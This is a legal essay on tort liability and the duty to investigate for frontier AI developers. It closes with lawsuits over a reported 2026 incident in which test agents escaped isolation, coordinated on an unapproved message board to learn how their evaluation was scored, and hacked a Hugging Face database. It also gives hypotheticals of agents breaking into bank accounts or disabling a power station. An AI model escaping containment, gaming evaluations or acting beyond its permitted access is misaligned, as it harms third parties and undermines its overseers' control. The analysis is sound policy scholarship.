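# Liability and due diligence for developers of potentially catastrophic AI systems

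## Liability law and the harms it would have to cover

Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue whoever caused it, even if they had no contract with them. It already applies to companies that build advanced AI systems. If a model helps somebody spread a disease, or an AI agent (a model that carries out plans on a computer with little supervision) wrecks a hospital's records, the victims can ask a court to make the developer pay damages, though it is much less certain that they would win. The outcome often depends on what the developer knew, or should have found out, about the danger beforehand. The hardest cases concern risks that the developer could not have assessed itself, either because only outsiders had the skill or information to do so or because nobody did.

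Only a few companies are frontier developers, meaning that they train models at or near the highest current level of capability. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies do most of their work in the United States, where tort law is mostly state law that judges have built up case by case. Fifty similar but not identical sets of rules could therefore apply to the same accident.

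### What a claimant has to prove

Most tort claims over accidents are claims of negligence, meaning liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) uses the example of a motorist who looks at a phone and causes a fatal crash. The claimant must ordinarily prove that the driver owed the victim a duty of reasonable care, as every motorist does to other people on the road; that the driver breached that duty by looking at the phone; that the victim suffered damage of a kind that courts recognise, such as injury or broken property; and that the breach caused the damage. Lost revenue on its own often does not count as damage. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the crash would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them was direct enough, which usually means that a reasonable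 driver could have anticipated this kind of harm. Most of the difficulty in applying negligence law to AI starts with this last requirement, which lawyers call foreseeability.

A claimant who proves all this receives compensatory damages, a sum meant to cover the loss. In exceptional cases of very bad conduct, a court may add punitive damages, which go beyond the loss to punish or deter.

The same elements apply to a company that builds AI. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a developer owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have never used its products. Courts decide whether the developer took that care by looking at precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry practice, so a developer that skips a precaution all its competitors take is in a weak position.

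*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives an inequality that some scholars use as the test of breach, and notes that others dispute it. Under this test, conduct is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss, and B is what the defendant stood to gain by acting as it did (for a skipped precaution, the time and money saved). L is enormous in a catastrophe, so even a small P can justify an expensive precaution. But the inequality can't be applied without a figure for P, and it doesn't help with a danger the defendant had never heard of.

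Courts also tend to ask narrow questions about breach. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), Weil observes that if a driver hits someone with an SUV, the court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to others. Weil, a law professor who wants much heavier liability for AI developers, expects the same in AI cases. A court would examine how the company tested and safeguarded its model, but probably not its decision to build and deploy a poorly understood system.

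### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, people must pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Someone who blasts with dynamite must pay a person hit by the rubble, and the owner of a pet tiger must pay a person it bites. Courts reserve this rule for activities they regard as abnormally dangerous. In deciding which activities qualify, they consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how much the activity is worth to society and how common it is. Weil wants courts to include the training and deployment of frontier AI among these activities.

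Van der Merwe and colleagues think that could conceivably happen, since only a handful of firms do this work and the risks may turn out to be unusually large. They also describe two obstacles. Courts seldom add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its control. The second obstacle may matter less for AI than for explosives, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it arguably keeps control of it.

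Product liability, which holds manufacturers responsible for harm from defective products, falls between the two. Suppose a bottle of soda explodes in a customer's hand. The customer has to show that a commercial seller sold the bottle, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone at the bottling plant was careless. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes a practical reason for such a rule, which the California judge Roger Traynor gave in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. An injured person is unlikely to be familiar with the manufacturing process, and so is badly placed to identify the cause of the defect.

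Product liability, which lawyers often call strict, is only partly so. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that it remains strict for manufacturing defects, such as one cracked bottle in a good batch. If the glass in every bottle is too thin, the claim is for defective design, and the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. If the label should have mentioned heat, the claim is for inadequate warning. Over the years, courts have moved design and warning claims close to negligence.

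An AI model's worst behaviour would probably fall on the negligence-like side of that line. Ramakrishnan doubts that even egregious flaws in a model count as manufacturing defects. Every copy of a model contains the same weights, the numbers that determine what it does, so a flaw in one copy is in all of them, as with the thin glass. A victim who persuaded a court to treat a model as a product might still have to argue about what a reasonable developer would have built.

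It is also unsettled whether a model is a product. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the most common view in 2024 seemed to be that software is not a product unless it comes inside a physical object. Two years later, Ramakrishnan still found no state court that had clearly resolved the question. Even if models were products, product liability would miss some harms, because it depends on commercial sale or distribution, and a model can do harm while its developer is using it in-house or after someone steals its weights.

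On Ramakrishnan's reading, negligence is currently the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, but the law is still developing. The American Law Institute, a private body, has a project on civil liability for AI, and American judges often follow the institute's statements of the common law. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists Ramakrishnan among the project's reporters, the scholars who do the drafting.

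### Who gains and who bears the risk

Tort law serves both to compensate victims and to deter harm. Most of the people who want to use it against catastrophic AI care more about deterrence, and their argument comes from economics. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Weil gives an example in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, in which OpenAI sells a product to a customer at a price that does not reflect the risk to third parties. Weil (2024) writes in *The limits of liability* that developers and their customers keep most of the benefit of more capable AI, while most of the risk falls on people who had no choice in the matter. If the developer must pay for the harm, the risk becomes one of its own costs, which gives it a reason to take precautions as long as they save more than they cost, and to wait when no available precaution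 is good enough. The company, which has most of the expertise, has to work out which precautions are effective, so the government does not need to know.

Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $200 million but carries a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $500 million. Without liability, the developer releases the model, and the world is on average $300 million worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would owe compensation for the damage, so it would delay the release until it had made the model safer.

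If the model would also bring outsiders $400 million of benefits that the developer isn't paid for, perhaps by finding flaws in widely used software, the release would be worth $100 million on balance. A strictly liable developer would still expect to lose $300 million and would still withhold the model. This is one of Ramakrishnan's chief reasons for preferring negligence. A court deciding whether a release was reasonable can consider the benefits to outsiders, whereas strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm regardless of those benefits.

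Weil argues that liability need not stifle innovation because customers who value AI will pay higher prices to cover the risk. This holds for benefits the customers themselves receive but not for benefits that spill over to people who buy nothing, so the strength of the argument depends largely on how big those spillover benefits are compared with the risks.

The incentive also covers only harms for which somebody can sue. Election interference and misinformation rarely produce an individual with a claim, and Weil would leave them to other policies, as would van der Merwe and colleagues. By contrast, a fatal cyberattack or an engineered epidemic kills and injures people, so there would be plenty of claimants.

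### What counts as a catastrophe

American legislators have chosen a fairly low threshold. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), treats a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act originally required 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the state has since amended it to match California's figure, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

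Fifty serious injuries is the scale of a bad train crash. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion, ten times the statutory threshold for property damage. Some events that meet the definition would therefore be small enough for courts and insurers to handle already. But the definition has no upper limit, so it also covers a disaster that kills a million people, for which no company could pay.

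California counts such an event only if it results from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model through every step seems to fall outside this list, though the victims could still sue under ordinary tort law.

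The more useful distinction for a tort claim is between misuse, in which a person uses a model to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and cases in which AI agents act outside their developer's control. On misuse, Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and that Anthropic delayed the public release of one of its own models because of its hacking ability. The public record contains no successful act of biological terrorism carried out with a model's help. Agents have already acted outside their developer's control on a smaller scale. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

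When someone misuses an AI system to cause harm, the developer can argue that the misuser is responsible. Modern courts tend to accept that defense only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and van der Merwe and colleagues think developers will struggle to claim this because many of them have publicly warned of such misuse. But some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for plainly foreseeable misuse, and states may split over AI as they have over guns. When an AI agent causes harm on its own, the developer has no human wrongdoer to blame, so the dispute is instead about whether anyone could have predicted what the agent did.

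California's definition of catastrophic risk has a similar limit, since it covers only risks that are "foreseeable and material". It excludes a danger that no reasonable developer could have anticipated, however many people it kills.

### What the developer knew

A developer's knowledge of a risk can be in one of four states.

A developer's own tests may show that a model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, and the developer may release it anyway, behind a filter that its engineers expect people to get round. A claimant is in the best position when the developer knew of the danger, but that knowledge alone does not win the case. Weil imagines a company that does all the standard testing and safety training, after which someone gets past the safeguards and uses the model to run a massive internet scam. The company would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew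 that the safeguards were unlikely to hold, because the claimant must still identify an established precaution that the company failed to take and that would have prevented the harm.

A developer may not have known about a risk that it could have discovered through its own testing. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a company that releases a system without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it. Within months, a bad actor uses the system to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. If a competent evaluation would have revealed that the system could help build such a worm, a court can treat the company as knowing what it should have found out, which lawyers call constructive knowledge.

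Sometimes only outsiders could have found the danger, because they have skills, access or secret information that the developer lacks. Suppose a company's biologists test a model and see nothing alarming, but one answer that they took for a routine laboratory tip solves the problem that had held up a foreign weapons programme. Only government scientists with security clearance would recognise this, and the developer may not have realised that there was anything to ask them.

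Sometimes nobody could have found a danger in advance. A modern AI model is a vast array of numbers produced by training, not written by programmers, and Ramakrishnan describes it as "largely opaque to human understanding". A model might pass every test that any company or government knows how to run. Months later, millions of copies exchanging messages as they work might together shut down a power grid, through an interaction that no existing method could have revealed.

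The serious disputes are about the weapons programme and the power grid. Somebody could have caught the problem in the weapons case, so a court would have to decide whether reasonable care included consulting them. No enquiry would have helped in the power grid case, so a negligence claim would fail for lack of a careless act or omission, and the developer would pay only if a stricter rule applied.

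In real cases, the two sides will dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. In another example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer predicted this, yet the three think the possibility was at least arguably foreseeable. Much depends on how generally one describes the event. Perhaps nobody could have known that this model would break into these accounts by this method, but researchers have worried for years that a model with an open-ended goal might break the law to reach it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns against letting developers forecast benefits confidently while claiming that they cannot predict harms. Judges also have considerable discretion, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that they sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because it seems unfair to make the defendant pay for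 it.

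## The duty to investigate under negligence law

A defendant who did not know about a danger can still lose a negligence case. Courts compare the defendant with a reasonable person in the same position. If that person would have known of the danger, or would have looked for it and found it, the defendant has constructive knowledge. Courts do not make allowances for personal shortcomings. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, points out that they judge a newly licensed teenager and a professional racing driver by the same standard. A hobbyist who builds an AI model would likewise have to know what a reasonably prudent AI modeller knows. The standard depends on the type of work, so a court might expect a modeller to have the equivalent of a doctorate but much less of somebody who cleans training data.

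However, nobody can sue a developer under negligence law merely for failing to investigate. As Choi notes, a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may get a ticket but has not committed the tort of negligence. Once someone is hurt, the victim can sue over a careless failure to investigate, as well as over weak safeguards or poor security. The court then has to decide how much investigation was reasonable.

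### The price of an enquiry

The usual starting point is the inequality P × L > B, which lawyers call the Hand formula. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944, men from a tug readjusted the lines that held a row of barges to a pier in New York Harbor. The row broke loose, and one barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. The man who looked after it had left 21 hours earlier. Had he been on board, he would have found the leak and called to two nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat.

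Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). He gave no figures, but reasoned that barges were constantly moving in and out of a crowded wartime harbour, that hurried men might not do the work carefully, and that it was fair to require a bargee aboard during working hours. The barge's owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The bargee could not have stopped the row of barges from breaking loose, but he could have noticed the damage, so Hand first applied the formula to a precaution that provided information.

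Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on testing whether a new model helps people grow dangerous viruses. A reasonable developer would estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that the untested model contributes to a $50 billion outbreak, and the tests would reveal any such danger in time to fix it. P × L is $5 million, so skipping the tests is negligent. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, P × L would be $500,000 and the developer could reasonably skip them. In the first case, if the tests would catch the danger only one time in five, they would prevent an expected loss of $1 million, which is less than they cost.

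But a developer may need the tests to learn whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. It can't escape liability by never making an estimate, because a court will use the estimate that a reasonable developer would have made before release, based on earlier models, published research and competitors' findings. For a new capability, that evidence may support either figure. The jurors who choose between them will also know that the disaster happened, which makes the higher probability easier to believe.

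### Ignorance as a breach

Hand had already dealt with missing information in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York passed in fair weather by the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale rose the next day and each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau at Arlington had been broadcasting forecasts twice a day, but neither tug received them because the masters' own radio sets were not working.

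Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the tugs' owner could argue that it had followed the usual practice of the industry. Hand rejected this defence. A whole trade, he wrote, "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and courts must in the end decide what care requires. A radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it protected a tug against dangers of which its crew could "learn in no other way". By the same reasoning, a developer that releases a model without testing whether it can help with biological weapons cannot defend itself merely by showing that its competitors skip the tests too.

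The court also considered what the tugs would have done with a forecast. Four other tows had taken shelter that afternoon, at least partly because of the broadcasts, and the master of one of the two tugs testified that he would have taken shelter too if he had received a report like the evening one. Anyone who sues over a failure to investigate has to prove something similar. The victim of an engineered epidemic would need to show that a competent evaluation would have revealed the danger, and that a prudent developer would then have fixed the model or withheld it.

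Forty years later, the Fifth Circuit went further in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), an asbestos case. An insulation worker exposed to asbestos from the 1930s to 1968 had developed asbestosis and mesothelioma. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. But one medical witness counted dozens of articles on asbestos and its effects published before 1935, and an expert called by the manufacturers agreed that the danger was common knowledge in the 1930s. None of the companies had ever tested its products' effects on the people who installed them.

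The court in *Borel* held each manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert in its own products. A manufacturer must therefore keep up with the science and test what it sells, doing research in proportion to the danger. It may not wait for others to report a danger. *Borel* was a product liability case, but the judges said that strict liability and negligence set essentially the same standard for a failure to warn. The jury had nevertheless found two manufacturers strictly liable but not negligent for the same omission, which the judges called puzzling but let stand.

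The proportionality rule in *Borel* suits frontier AI well, since a company whose model might help kill thousands of people would have to do far more research than one that makes a spelling checker. The case is a weaker guide to dangers that nobody has documented, because the asbestos companies had ignored decades of published findings. It is also in some tension with Choi's view that a reasonable AI modeller need not adopt cutting-edge research before it is well established in practice. If a better method of testing for dangerous abilities came out six months before a release, a court following *Borel* might expect the developer to know about it, but one following Choi might not expect the developer to have used it. The argument for at least trying the new method gets stronger as the possible harm increases.

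Buying a component from a good supplier does not remove the duty to investigate. In *MacPherson v. Buick*, a New York case included in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a car collapsed because the spokes of a wheel were made of defective wood. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable manufacturer, but reasonable inspection could have revealed the defect, and the court held that Buick should have inspected it. A company that builds an agent on another company's model is in a similar position, although a model it can reach only over the internet is much harder to inspect than a wooden wheel.

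### Blame for not knowing

These rulings have a counterpart in moral philosophy, where philosophers dispute whether people deserve blame for harm they did unwittingly if their ignorance was their own fault. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) separates the harmful act from an earlier "benighting act", by which a person leaves himself ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, a new gym employee who throws away the operating booklet unread. He later presses what he takes to be a light switch, but it starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm.

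John is at fault for throwing away the booklet, but less clearly to blame for the broken arm. Smith describes three views of culpable ignorance. It is no excuse for the later act on the conservative view, a partial excuse on the moderate view, and a complete excuse on the liberal view. Suppose a developer cancels a biological evaluation to meet a launch date, then releases a model that helps somebody start an epidemic. The developer is to blame for the epidemic on the conservative view, but on the liberal view it is to blame only for cancelling the evaluation, exactly as much as a competitor that cancelled the same evaluation and whose model caused no harm.

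Smith concluded in 1983 that only moral luck, the idea that blame can depend on how things turn out, could support the conservative and moderate views. She now thinks that even moral luck does not fully support them. Tort liability depends on luck either way, because a developer whose negligence happens to harm no one has no victim to compensate.

Zimmerman and Rosen, whose argument the encyclopedia sets out, make a more sweeping reply. They argue that John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he knew at the time that it was wrong, or if his ignorance resulted from an earlier fault for which he is to blame. The same test applies to that earlier fault, and to any before it, so he is not to blame for any of it unless the chain ends in something he knew was wrong.

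This reply has little force against a company that knows what an evaluation is for and cancels it to save time, because the chain ends with that knowing decision. It is much stronger when nobody at the company realised there was a question to ask, as when its biologists mistake a vital step in a weapons programme for a routine laboratory tip. Courts can still order compensation then, because negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have realised and requires no guilty mind. The moral argument bears more directly on punitive damages. Miller (2018), in *Circumstantial ignorance and mitigated blameworthiness*, argues that even culpable ignorance can reduce blame, because someone who acts unknowingly may show less ill will. That would be a reason to punish an ignorant developer less than one that knew.

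### Small risks and unexpected accidents

A developer may admit that it could have discovered a risk but argue that the risk was too small to act on. The leading case on this point arose from a fire in Sydney Harbour. In October 1951, engineers on a ship called the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled a large quantity of furnace oil into the water. The oil drifted around a wharf where men were repairing ships with welding torches. The wharf's manager stopped the work, consulted the manager of the wharf where the ship had been refuelling, and resumed after being assured that it was safe. Two days after the spill, the oil caught fire, probably because hot metal fell on something flammable floating in it.

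The fire led to two lawsuits with opposite results. The wharf's owners lost theirs because the judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water. The owners of two damaged ships sued separately and won in 1966 in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, decided by the Privy Council, the London court that then heard appeals from Australia. This time the trial judge had found that the *Wagon Mound*'s officers would have thought a fire possible, though only in very exceptional circumstances. The findings differed partly because proving that the fire was foreseeable would help the ships' owners but could have hurt the wharf's owners. The wharf's own manager had restarted the welding, so if the officers could have foreseen the fire, he arguably could have too, and at that time a claimant who was partly at fault recovered nothing.

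The Privy Council held that a reasonable person guards against a real risk, even a small one, unless there is a good reason to ignore it. It contrasted the oil spill with an earlier case, *Bolton v. Stone*, in which a ball hit out of a cricket ground injured a woman. Batsmen had hit a ball into the quiet road outside about six times in 28 years. The cricket club was not negligent, because the chance of hitting anybody was tiny and a reasonable person could weigh it against the trouble of removing it. Spilling oil was illegal and wasted the ship's money, and stopping it would have cost nothing, so there was no excuse for ignoring even a remote chance of fire.

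Releasing an AI model is more like playing cricket than spilling oil, because it has benefits that a court would take into account. But a model can do vastly more harm than a cricket ball that injures one person in the road, and some investigations cost little compared with building the model. A developer that declined to run a cheap, effective test for a real chance of mass death could not defend itself just by showing that the chance was small.

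A developer might be liable for an accident even if nobody could have predicted how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workmen left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him severely. The experts agreed that no one would have expected an explosion. The House of Lords still ruled for the boy, because it was foreseeable that a child playing with the lamps might burn himself, and the judges thought the distinction between burning and exploding too fine to defeat his claim.

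American courts don't have to follow British decisions, but Choi gives essentially the same rule for them. The precise manner of the injury is unimportant if the developer should have foreseen its general nature. If a developer should have expected its agents to break into other people's computers, it would not be excused because they used a route nobody imagined, just as the unexpected paraffin explosion did not excuse the defendant in that case. But suppose the developer had reason to expect only bad advice to customers, and an agent disables a power station. The developer could then argue that its case resembles the first *Wagon Mound* case, where the spill polluted the harbour but the claim was for an unforeseeable fire. Choi thinks a developer would probably be liable even if its system was too unpredictable for it to foresee the specific harm, because it had sent out "a volatile system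 without proper controls". He thinks the developer has a better defence if somebody else has retrained the model and it now behaves very differently.

### What a public warning proves

Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that frontier developers' own public warnings make it hard for them to call misuse unforeseeable. This is clearest when the warning was specific, for instance that a model might help people make biological weapons. A vague warning, such as an executive's statement that AI might end civilisation, is less useful to a victim because it does not identify a kind of harm that the company could have tested for.

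Even a specific warning shows only that the harm was foreseeable. The victim must still identify a test or safeguard that the developer omitted and that was worth its cost.

This may punish candour, since a company that says nothing leaves less evidence against itself, but the objective standard limits the problem. A silent developer is still expected to know what competitors and scientists have published, just as the asbestos manufacturers were expected to know about articles from the 1930s. Silence helps mainly when the company knows more than everybody else, for instance from its own unpublished tests, which is also when outsiders most need a warning.

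### Putting the burden on the developer

Much of the uncertainty about what was foreseeable comes from the developer's control over the evidence. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) makes this central to its argument for an affirmative duty to investigate. People can usually predict one another's behaviour because they share a biology, experiences and some common sense, but Rane argues that these are poor guides to AI. One image classifier seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow, which was in the background of most of its training pictures of wolves. When Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, Claude stocked it with metal cubes. One reassuring answer from a model also proves little, because the model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions.

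Users cannot be expected to anticipate such behaviour, especially from a system that talks like a sensible person. The developer is much better placed to do so because it has the expertise, the computing power and access to the model's internals. According to Rane, the paradox is that the harm an AI system might do becomes foreseeable largely through its developer's diligence, yet the developer has little incentive to be diligent.

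Rane would therefore require developers to study their models' behaviour thoroughly, record their efforts to correct harmful tendencies, and explain the results to outsiders. Courts would presume that AI behaves unpredictably and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions with published analyses, independent tests on a representative sample of real uses, and data and code that others could check. Judges would ask who supplied the test data and whether the company left out unpleasant examples. The rule of *res ipsa loquitur* is a precedent, since it can require a defendant who controlled the thing that caused an injury to rebut an inference of fault.

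The presumptions would make a large practical difference. A victim ordinarily has to prove what a proper investigation would have found, often without access to the model. Under Rane's scheme, a developer that had not investigated would have to rebut the presumption against it. This seems fair where nobody has the evidence because the developer did not investigate.

Some of the details are weaker. Rane writes that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no analyses of how their systems could go wrong, but they now publish system cards, which describe a model's safety tests and results. Those cards may omit important things, but a court could examine them. A representative sample of real uses would also be a poor test for catastrophe, because so few users are trying to grow a virus that the sample might include none of them. Testers have to search for such misuse deliberately. A presumption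 against using AI wherever it could cause serious harm is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, since the same system drafts birthday invitations and answers questions about virology.

Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who test a model's abilities by asking it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes from the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. The company may be liable for failing to contain the experiment, so a duty to investigate has to include a duty to investigate safely.

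### When the developer cannot assess the risk

Rane's argument is strongest when the developer can do the testing itself. If the developer lacks the necessary skill or information, a victim could argue that it should have found somebody who had them. *The T.J. Hooper* supports this argument. The tugs' masters could not have forecast the gale themselves, but the court required radios that would have let them hear the weather bureau's forecasts. A developer without virologists could hire some, pay an outside laboratory or ask a government agency for help. A court could find it negligent for doing none of these if the cost was modest compared with the danger.

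The tugs in The T.J. Hooper needed only a cheap radio to hear the weather forecasts. Government weapons scientists do not broadcast what they know, and they may refuse to examine a model or to tell the developer what they found. A developer that never asks them is still like a tug without a radio. If it asks and gets no answer, it has done what it could to find out, but it must still decide whether to release the model without that answer.

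A victim could argue that releasing the model was itself the breach. Drivers who need glasses are negligent if they drive without them, even though they are not negligent for having poor eyesight. By the same reasoning, a developer that cannot tell whether its model would help someone start an epidemic should withhold the model, or release it only to a small group, until somebody can tell. This argument also makes causation easier to prove. The victim need not show what a missing test would have found, because the model could not have helped the attacker if it had not been released.

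The Hand formula still applies, but B is now the cost of waiting. Suppose that outside specialists could take a month to determine whether the model that might contribute to a $50 billion outbreak would do so, at a total cost of $30 million to the developer and its customers. If the chance of an outbreak is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $50 million and the developer should wait. At 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $5 million and going ahead is reasonable, even though skipping a $2 million in-house test at the same odds would have been negligent. Release without assessment is therefore negligent only when the danger is serious enough to justify the delay and waiting would produce useful information. If no specialist will be able to answer the question in the foreseeable future, the cost of waiting could approach the whole value of the model.

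Courts may not readily accept such a claim, since Weil expects them not to examine the basic decision to deploy a model. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose frontier models. A victim might do better to allege a narrower failure, such as not starting with a limited release, because a court can compare that precaution with what the developer did.

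### Care without reliable tests

The duty to investigate assumes that someone can say what a competent investigation involves. Hand could require a radio because radios worked, but methods for examining AI models are less dependable. Rane describes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced a model. They gained some popularity until researchers found that untrained models produced similar-looking maps. Models' explanations of their own decisions can also be persuasive but wrong. Choi quotes the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on the "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". If experts cannot agree on which tests work, a jury has little basis for deciding that a developer ran too few.

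Choi nevertheless defends negligence, because it directs attention to what the people who build AI do. Strict liability makes a developer use any superior knowledge it has about reducing harm. If it has no such knowledge, Choi argues, strict liability is only a deterrent penalty. He is also fairly optimistic that standards will emerge, since commercial AI systems rely on similar techniques and few people have the skills and resources to build them. Violating a government standard could then count as evidence of negligence, and complying with it could be persuasive, though not conclusive, evidence of care.

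Until then, Choi suggests that courts might treat AI developers like doctors and lawyers. These professionals owe customary care, so they are liable if they depart from the established practices of their field. A doctor who follows a respectable minority school is not liable for doing so, even if most doctors disagree. Developers would still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices. The US Federal Trade Commission and others have begun to list such practices in cybersecurity, and Choi wants a similar effort for AI.

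Customary care would give juries something definite to apply, but it would bring back much of the defence that Hand rejected in *The T.J. Hooper*. The danger is greater for frontier AI than for medicine, where customs develop among many doctors who see how their patients fare. Frontier developers are few, they are competing with one another, and none of them has yet had a catastrophe to learn from. If all of them skipped an expensive test, skipping it would be the custom. Customary care is therefore a better rule for the routine details of building a model than for deciding whether to look for catastrophic risks at all.

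Even without reliable tests, some courses of action are more careful than others. A test that finds a dangerous ability is useful, even if finding none proves little. A developer that knows its tests may miss something can release the model to a few users first, watch how they use it, and keep the power to withdraw it. Courts can judge whether the developer took those steps without deciding which evaluation is best.

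Some risk will remain even after a developer takes every reasonable precaution. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties. Negligence law has never required anyone to eliminate risk, so a developer that takes reasonable care has met its duty. The people its agents injure anyway must bear the loss themselves unless some other rule makes the developer pay.

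## The lawsuits over AI agents that broke into other systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was doing the kind of testing that a duty to investigate would call for, and the testing caused harm. The company was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released could carry out cyberattacks. It meant to keep the models in an isolated environment, but City & State PA (2026) reports that they reached the internet and hacked into a Hugging Face database.

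METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

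Three lawsuits followed in San Francisco. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. Four other nonprofits sued OpenAI and four of its competitors on 12 November, and Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on behalf of California on 16 November. The plaintiffs' claims about the companies' conduct are allegations until a court finds them proved.

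### What California alleges

Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance. A public nuisance is conduct that endangers or obstructs a large number of people, such as fouling a town's water. The state can bring both claims without proving that anyone was seriously injured. It can therefore sue over unsafe testing before anyone has been harmed, when a negligence claim would fail.

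The unfair competition claim largely alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to contain them. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its own policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, called for. In the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests threaten any computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from them.

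The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and it allegedly knew that its models could act destructively and deceptively to finish a task. During testing, it also deliberately left out protections that it builds into its public models. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources.

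OpenAI knew of the danger if its staff saw the signs and ignored them, but if they missed the signs, the state has to rely on constructive knowledge.

OpenAI could argue that nobody predicted hundreds of agents would organise themselves on a message board to find out how they were being scored. That is probably true but may not help much, because the precise manner of an accident is usually unimportant if its general nature was foreseeable, as in the case of the boy and the paraffin lamp. A company that tests models for their hacking ability should expect that the models may hack something if they get out.

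Leaving out the protections was not necessarily careless either, because a test of a model's full abilities would reveal little if the model refused to try. But leaving them out made an escape more dangerous, which justified spending more on containment and monitoring. The alleged lack of monitoring is the strongest part of the state's case, because monitoring can work even when nobody understands why a model behaves as it does.

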